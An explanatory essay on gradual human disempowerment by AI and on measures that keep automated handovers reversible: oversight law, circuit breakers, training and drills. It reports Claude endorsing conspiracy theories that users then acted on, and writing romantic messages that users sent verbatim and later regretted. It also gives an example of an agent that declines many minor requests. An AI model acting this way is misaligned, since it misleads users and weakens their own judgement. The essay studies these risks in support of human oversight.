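- **AI will pursue harmful incentives more effectively than people do.** Companies already use software to find out which posts and videos hold people's attention longest, sometimes at the users' expense. It is less clear how far this extends to other industries.
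- **Losing influence in one area weakens people in the others.** The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. But many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned advertising for them, so the same history shows that people can recover.
- **The loss would be permanent.** There is no precedent for this. Every past regime depended on people and could collapse when they stopped cooperating, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think AI would be different, but it also means that no historical case can confirm their view.

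Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step in such a chain is not evidence for the next. People who had lost influence might later regain it, so the catastrophic conclusion holds only if every realistic way of regaining it disappears.

Owning shares in AI companies might be one such way, since it could let people who lost their wages keep some economic power. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning from the researcher Beren Millidge that English landowners started the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the landowners stayed rich for a long time, and a society in which everyone lost power but stayed that comfortable would not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

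### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out how societies react. In his view, *Gradual Disempowerment* treats technology as driving events and people as passive, and it describes only feedback loops that make matters worse. He finds it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, since political conflict has accompanied other major technologies. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

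Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money. Similarly, people who fear losing their jobs to AI could strike, or elect governments that restrict it, long before AI could do those jobs. Such an upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, might prevent gradual disempowerment or cause a different disaster.

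Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to resist, including laws that require human oversight, taxes on AI and cultural opposition to it, but expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. Companies have more reason to evade a restriction the more money it costs them. A country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may also fall behind one that doesn't, just as the lender that kept human review lost business to its rival. Some of the social forces Jedlička lists would also make resistance harder, such as people's emotional attachment to AI systems and the difficulty of leaving a technology once everything has been built around it.

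Resistance is more likely to work if it comes early, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. If workers strike when AI can do a fifth of their work, they can stop the other four-fifths. If they wait until it can do 95 per cent, their employers may hardly notice. Jedlička's objection is therefore most persuasive about the early stages, when people have the most power but the smallest losses to complain about. It gives a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is the default outcome, but it does not show that people would win.

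### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect change to be much slower. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into useful products, and changing how organisations operate. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

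Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control. As machines took over physical labour, many people moved to operating and supervising them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think more and more jobs will consist of directing AI. A supervisor does not need to be cleverer than the system, because she can limit its access, audit its work and install automatic shut-offs. Companies also have a commercial reason to want such controls, since an unpredictable AI is a bad product.

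Slow adoption would make a great difference if people used the extra time to find out which handovers go wrong and change course before they lose their fallback. But a slow change can also be harder to resist, because no single year's change seems to matter. In Butler's account, people took generations to become dependent on steam.

The prediction about jobs is open to a similar doubt, because a person can have the job of directing AI without effectively controlling it. At the software company that doubled its output, the number of changes grew much faster than the number of reviewers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that managers chose this and could hire more reviewers now. The two sides disagree about whether managers would still have that choice after ten years of competition.

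### Haven't people always depended on things they don't understand?

People have long depended on systems they do not understand, and this alone has not disempowered them. Nobody understands the whole world economy. Few people could explain how their city gets its electricity, and many would die if the supply stopped for a month, but most would not say they have lost control to the power grid.

This is a strong objection to Kaczynski's argument, which relies mainly on dependence and complexity. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, because today's dependence is mutual. The electricity company needs its customers' money and its engineers' work. Its engineers understand their own parts of the grid, live in homes that need power too, and can go on strike. The danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would still depend on a system that could run without their work or money.

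People can lose a skill without losing control. Very few people can now navigate by the stars, and most people are better off with satellite navigation. The loss becomes serious if the new system fails and there is no substitute, or if somebody can use people's dependence on it to dictate where they go.

### What did 272 experts expect?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to judge 24 risks, including loss of human agency and autonomy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they knew about it, and 127 claimed expertise in loss of agency.

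Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this first assuming that companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that those companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts.

Without new measures, loss of agency was not among the five risks with the highest average severity, so its average was at most 3.44, where 3 means substantial harm and 4 means severe harm. With practical efforts, every risk had an average probability of catastrophe of at least 5 per cent, and only five were above 10 per cent. Loss of agency was not one of those five, so its average was between 5 and 10 per cent.

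The experts behind these averages differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. Their comments on loss of agency suggest they were also imagining different outcomes. One gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new measures and 5 per cent with them, citing gradual disempowerment. Another gave a 10 per cent chance of severe harm because people who rely on chatbots for emotional support might kill themselves. A third feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents "so critically that we will not be able to 'just turn it off'". Only the first and third were describing the kind of loss of control this section covers.

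Even a high average would not have shown that people are likely to lose control for good. The study's scale counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and a society can recover from that. The forecast also ends in 2030, while drift might take much longer. Saeri and colleagues say their scale may have made sudden disasters easier to imagine than gradual social change, which could have lowered the ratings for loss of agency. The mix of participants could have raised them. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

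### What happens in real conversations?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between Claude and ordinary users. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used an automated tool to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

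Sharma and colleagues defined disempowerment more narrowly than Kulveit and colleagues did. Under their definition, a conversation could disempower someone by giving her false beliefs, replacing her own values when she judged something, or leading her to act against those values. For example, if she asks Claude whether to leave her husband and it declares him a narcissist, she may adopt a judgement that isn't really hers. They mostly measured the potential for such harm, because they could seldom tell from a conversation what the user did next.

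Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The researchers also found evidence of actual harm, such as users adopting conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and then acting on them. In some conversations, users asked 50 to 100 times for romantic messages they could send word for word, and apparently sent them with few changes. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

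Even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 800,000 conversations a week with severe potential for false beliefs. This is only an illustration, because the rate for Claude was lower, and ChatGPT and its users may differ from Claude and its users.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The data come from conversations where users chose to give feedback, so a change in who gave feedback could explain the trend. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. This is some evidence for the premise that AI will serve harmful incentives effectively, since a company that trained its model to earn approval could unintentionally make the problem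 worse.

The study gives little evidence about whether a society could take its decisions back. It examined single conversations with one company's product, so it could not show whether a person relied on Claude more each month or what she would have decided without it. The people who regretted their messages had noticed the mistake and could write the next message themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could still be right even if the rates had been zero, because a person with accurate beliefs and firm values can lose her job, and her influence with it.

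### What would count for or against drift?

Testing AI models one at a time is unlikely to settle the question. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and notes that the leading AI companies' tests typically cover the sudden kind. Gradual loss would appear in statistics about the economy and government. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and its share of the economy, measured separately from the shares of labour and capital. The table lists other results that would favour one side or the other.

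| What to watch | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | Labour's share falls for many years while the economy grows | Labour's share holds steady as AI does more of the work |
| Governments that live on taxes from AI companies | They neglect citizens more than other governments do | They treat citizens as well as governments that need income tax |
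| Laws that limit AI | Governments repeal them because rival countries have none | They last, even when they cost companies money |
| Training | People stop learning trades before AI can do them reliably | Enough people keep learning them to do the work unaided |
| Attempts to go back | Organisations that want to stop using a system find they can't | They switch back at a cost they can bear |

In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI makes workers more productive, then collapse before AI can do every task. Rising wages in the next few years would therefore fit both their view and Narayanan and Kapoor's. This makes Kulveit and colleagues' argument hard to refute early on, which is a weakness in it and a reason to watch the other measures.

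Attempts to go back are more informative because they test the disputed step directly, and a few have already been made. In 2019, Australia stopped using income averaging to claim debts from benefit recipients, and its benefits system carried on. In 2022, Southwest Airlines tried to assign crews by hand for a few days and had to cut its schedule by two-thirds. Both the benefits system and the airline were surrounded by organisations that still worked normally, and a society that had automated everything would not have that help.

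## What keeps a handover reversible?

Southwest Airlines and the Australian government found out whether they could reverse a handover only after their automated systems had done harm. Lawmakers have tried to ensure in advance that handovers can be reversed, usually by requiring a person to take part in the decision.

### The right to a human decision

The best-known law on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when another law authorises it with safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.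 Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, as a woman known in court papers as OQ discovered when a lender turned her down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender would not normally know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score behind it.

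The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of the article.

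An inspector could apply the same reasoning inside a single office. If the staff reject 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and can give no reasons of their own, the score determines the outcome, no matter who signs the letter. Under a section headed *Automated individual decision-making*, British law now counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

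The European rule may change. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the European Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed their own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*).

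The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. Instead of giving a right to the person affected, Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what a supervisor must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
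- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt police and border work.

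These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amending law, published by the Council of the EU (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

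Article 14 covers noticing, judging and stopping fairly well, which are three of the four conditions of control. It does not require anyone to be able to do the work once the system is stopped. It also sets no time limit, and a supervisor who needs two weeks to reverse an output can reverse it only in a formal sense. Being aware of automation bias may not help much, given the evidence that training and instructions do not prevent it.

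### Can such laws make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argued that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human review reassures the public and officials, and governments then adopt systems they would otherwise have to reject. The promise also moves responsibility from the people who chose the system to the junior employee who is supposed to correct it.

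Suppose a city considers a program that would wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 applicants for housing aid. The council would not accept that error rate, but it approves the program after the supplier adds a reviewer and predicts that she will catch 90 of the mistakes. If she catches only 20, the program wrongly refuses 80 people. Those people would have avoided this if nobody had proposed a reviewer, because the council would have rejected the program.

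One reply to Green is that these laws also create duties, and give people grounds to challenge an organisation that neglects them. Without Article 22, OQ would have had a much weaker claim to an explanation. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam applied the same article in favour of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. Because the law requires a real reviewer, the court had reason to examine what the staff had done, and it found their part in most cases little more than symbolic.

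Legal challenges are slow. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, after which her case had to go back to the German court. Someone whose rent is due within days needs an answer sooner. A lawsuit is also much easier for an organised group of drivers than for one person who doesn't know that software was involved.

Green wanted to keep oversight, but he proposed that before an agency uses an algorithm, it must justify using one at all, show evidence that the people overseeing it can do the job, and put both to democratic review. This is compatible with the reply, since a law could require that evidence and let people sue if it is missing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that official frameworks currently describe what overseers must do but rarely consider whether they realistically can.

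The evidence would have to cover more than a single person at a screen. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, the developers who build it and the people it affects. For instance, a risk score that looks certain may discourage an officer from asking a colleague for advice. Her argument is theoretical, but it fits the benefit scandals, where the people who could see the errors had no way to reach anyone who could correct the system.

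### The person nearest the machine

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The employee behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last few seconds before the crash.

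They also found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and each time it reclassified her it discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The software sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

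Vasquez could therefore have prevented the crash only if she had noticed Herzberg herself, as an attentive driver probably would have. The safety board named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for failing to deal with complacency among its drivers. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings.

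In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a person who had only limited control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company. One of Elish's examples was the crash of Air France 447, after which much of the public discussion was about the pilots' errors.

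Vasquez is an awkward case for this idea because she had more control than many supervisors. Nothing stopped her from looking at the road, and Uber forbade drivers to use their phones. Excusing every bored supervisor would also give the next one less reason to pay attention. But punishing her didn't remove the one-second delay or add a second operator. A company that relies on one person to supervise a car that nearly always drives itself can expect some drivers to stop watching.

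Baum and colleagues suggest a way to hold both people and organisations to account. They argue that whoever sets the terms on which an AI agent works must answer for the result, even if they are not at fault, because they had the earlier chance to take precautions. Uber was testing a car, not an agent of the kind they discuss, but it had months to take precautions, compared with the few seconds Vasquez had.

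### Buying time automatically

If people are too slow to stop a system, it can sometimes stop itself and wait for them. Stock exchanges widely adopted this idea after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast.

According to a joint report by the two federal regulators, a fund had begun selling $4.1 billion of contracts that track the share market. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other firms' computers began passing the contracts rapidly back and forth, trading volume rose, so the program sold faster even though there were few real buyers. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago exchange's computer automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to climb.

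The five-second pause gave buyers time to come back, though it was too short for a committee to understand the crash. Economists still dispute how much the fund's program contributed to the fall, but the timing of the recovery is good evidence that the pause helped. Shares without such a pause did worse. Some traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

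American exchanges now use longer pauses, called circuit breakers. If a share stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. If the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, the whole market stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. Circuit breakers address the timing condition by giving people more time before harm occurs, rather than requiring them to decide faster.

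A circuit breaker, which pauses trading when prices fall too far, can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market after 7 per cent. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before prices reached the limit, and their selling pushed prices towards it. The breaker closed the market twice in its first four days of trading, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities then suspended the breaker. The American limits are wider, and they stopped the market on four days in March 2020 without a similar breakdown. Prices kept falling on some of those days because investors still had good reason to fear the pandemic after the pause.

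### Keeping the fallback in practice

Pausing a system for more than a short time is useful only if people can do its work. The direct way to keep that ability is to require people to use it. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train their pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable speed readings, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after more than 15 years without it, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation.

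It is hard to prove that such rules work, because airline crashes are rare and the navy has not had to fight without satellites. The earlier experiment with Boeing 747 pilots suggests that pilots should practise keeping track of the flight as well as handling the aircraft.

When the machine is better at a job, people who practise on real work make extra mistakes. Suppose a hospital's software gets 99 per cent of doses right and its pharmacists, working alone, get 97 per cent. If the pharmacists work out 200 of the month's 10,000 doses by hand, they make about six mistakes where the software would have made two. The hospital can avoid most of the extra harm by running the software afterwards and comparing the answers before a patient gets the drug. The pharmacists still work out each of those doses themselves, and the hospital learns how accurate they are without help.

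### Judging before seeing the answer

Asking people to decide first might also make them better supervisors. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal by replacing an ingredient. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice at once, with an explanation or a statement of how confident the AI was. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice, or ask to see it.

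Taken together, these obstacles reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing it immediately, but did not eliminate the problem. The benefit was greater for people who generally enjoyed thinking hard. Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best, so an employer who chose the design employees liked most would probably choose one that encouraged them to accept mistakes.

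A later experiment with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional opinion first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. People may become attached to an answer once they have written it down. On this evidence, judging first makes people more independent, which helps if they are good at the task or the AI is bad at it, but may otherwise make them less accurate.

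The radiologists did not take longer when they judged first, but in other jobs judging first could take much longer. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to work out a dose and half a minute to compare it with the software's, judging first takes five times as long as only looking at the recommendation. If she judged first in a random tenth of cases, her average time per case would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 minutes. This would keep her in practice and let the hospital notice if her judgement was getting worse, though it would not directly protect the other nine-tenths of cases.

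### Approval only where it matters

Another way to save people's attention is to ask for it less often. Singapore's government published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The Norwegian technology site Digi.no describes it as replacing continuous human monitoring with checkpoints, so that people approve only critical and irreversible steps. Technical limits restrict what an agent can do, and "watchdog" agents look for unusual behaviour and raise an alarm.

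If an agent takes 1,000 actions an hour and 20 of them are irreversible, a reviewer can check those 20 in 40 minutes at two minutes each. Reviewing all 1,000 at that pace would take more than 33 hours. Fewer requests may also keep the reviewer more alert, since Anthropic's testers who approved dangerous commands did worse after answering many other requests.

Limits on an agent's permissions do not depend on the pharmacist's alertness. An agent that can read the pharmacy's stock list but cannot delete from it will not remove an antidote. It also cannot tidy the list, so somebody else has to.

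It is hard to tell which steps are irreversible. Deleting an antidote from a stock list can cause irreversible harm, even though anyone can type the entry in again, because a poisoned patient may arrive while the antidote is not on the shelf. Small steps may also add up to damage that no single step reveals. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles mail for the head of a research group. It might decline dozens of minor requests, each for a sensible reason, and leave a group of colleagues feeling snubbed.

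One proposal is for the user to write down, before the agent starts, the rules and values it must respect and the conditions under which it must stop and ask her. Afterwards she reads the records and revises the instructions. This can fail if she leaves something out, the agent's software translates her instructions badly, the agent does not comply, or she does not inspect the results properly. The approach suits mail better than medicine, because after a mistake in the mail she can usually apologise to a colleague and correct the rule for next time. Nobody has yet shown how well it works in practice, and Singapore's framework is too new to have a record.

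### When the machine should take over

The US Air Force has saved lives by letting a machine overrule the pilot, whereas the designs so far try to keep a person able to overrule the machine. Its F-16 fighters have carried an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System since 2014. Pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have passed out when the force of a tight turn drained blood from the brain.

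The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that only an immediate recovery will avoid a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn and his aircraft dived towards the desert. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

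No human checks could have done this, since an unconscious pilot can't notice, judge or stop anything. The handover is still easy to accept. The system has one narrow task, and almost no pilot ever wants to hit the ground. It takes control for a few seconds and then returns it, so the pilot does nearly all the flying and keeps his skills. A conscious pilot can override it. If it fails to act, the pilot is usually no worse off than in an aircraft without it.

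Its designers also made it wait until almost the last moment to act. Acting earlier would lower the risk of hitting the ground, but it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might switch the system off. Waiting avoids most conflicts between the system and the pilot, because by then a competent, awake pilot would already have pulled up.

Like the F-16's system, the software that brought down the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft took control to prevent an accident, but it could act repeatedly on one faulty sensor. Its redesign limited its ability to do so. The F-16's record also doesn't support letting computers choose whom to shoot at, because its system uses a terrain map to locate the ground and doesn't have to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

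Unlike pulling an aircraft out of a dive, most decisions about people's lives take days, the right answer is open to dispute, and the machine makes them every day rather than once in a pilot's career. An organisation that hands over such decisions needs evidence that its own people can take control back.

### A drill for benefit suspensions

Suppose a benefits agency wants software to suspend payments to people who no longer qualify. The software would propose 2,000 suspensions a week, and officers could cancel each one before it took effect. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether such officers can provide the oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A form can confirm that they have a cancel button, but the agency has to test them to find out whether they would use it correctly. It can do this before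 any claimant's payments are at stake.

The figures below are invented, and a real agency would have to choose its own limits.

To test whether officers catch wrong suspensions, testers hide 60 of them among the officers' ordinary cases over four weeks. There are ten each of six types, such as confusing two people with the same name or averaging a seasonal worker's pay over the year. The testers also hide 60 correct suspensions, because an officer could catch every error by cancelling every suspension. All 120 claimants are fictitious, so nobody loses money.

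The officers catch 54 of the 60 errors, or 90 per cent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 95 per cent. But they caught all 50 errors of the other five types and only four of the ten caused by averaging. If averaging causes 60 per cent of the software's real mistakes, the officers would catch

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 100% = 64%

If 100 of the 2,000 weekly suspensions were wrong, 36 innocent people would lose their benefit each week, rather than the ten expected from the headline figure. The agency should therefore weight each type of error by how often it occurs.

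A benefits agency can test whether it could stop its payment software and correct an error before claimants suffer serious harm, such as losing their home. It first asks debt advisers how long claimants can manage without a payment. Suppose the answer is 14 days. Testers posing as claimants then ring the helpline to report the same error, without warning the staff. Staff take nine days to connect the calls, two to find a manager willing to stop the software, one to switch it off and four to get money back into people's accounts. The total is 16 days, two over the limit. Most of that time went on noticing the error, so the easiest fix is to count complaints by cause every day. If that cuts the nine days to two, the total falls to nine days, which is within the limit.

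An agency measuring how long it takes to reverse a handover has to count the time until the money arrives. If it counted only the time to switch the software off, it would record a single day.

The agency can test whether its handover is reversible by turning the software off for one busy day. Its officers must then decide 400 cases by hand, which takes 200 hours at half an hour each. Twenty officers working seven hours each have only 140 hours, so they decide 280 cases and leave 120. After a five-day week at that rate, the backlog would be 600.

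A backlog of suspensions is tolerable if the agency keeps paying people until an officer has decided. At £100 a week each, 600 undecided cases cost at most £60,000 a week. The same backlog would be unacceptable if the software approved new claims, because 600 people would be waiting with no money. Experienced officers should also check a sample of the day's decisions to see whether they are right as well as fast.

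Someone who does not benefit from the savings should decide which drill results would rule out the handover, and should publish those limits before the drill. Otherwise, managers will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

| Test | Result | Forbid the handover if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suspensions | 54 of 60 caught, but only 4 of 10 caused by averaging | Officers catch less than 80% overall or of any common type |
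| Correct suspensions | 3 of 60 cancelled | Officers cancel more than 10% |
| Stopping and repaying | 16 days | It takes more than 10 days |
| A day without the software | 280 of 400 cases decided | The backlog would leave anyone without money, or officers often decide wrongly |

This agency fails the first and third tests, so it must not let the software suspend anyone. It could start counting complaints daily, stop using averaged income and repeat the drill. It would need to repeat the drill anyway after each major update and at irregular intervals, because officers lose practice and the software's mistakes change. The drill can reveal only the kinds of error that testers think of, so they should add new kinds from real complaints.

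The agency should not punish officers for the errors they miss, because that would make them take the blame for a system that managers chose. Until it passes, the agency can still use the software to pick out files for officers to investigate while the payments continue.
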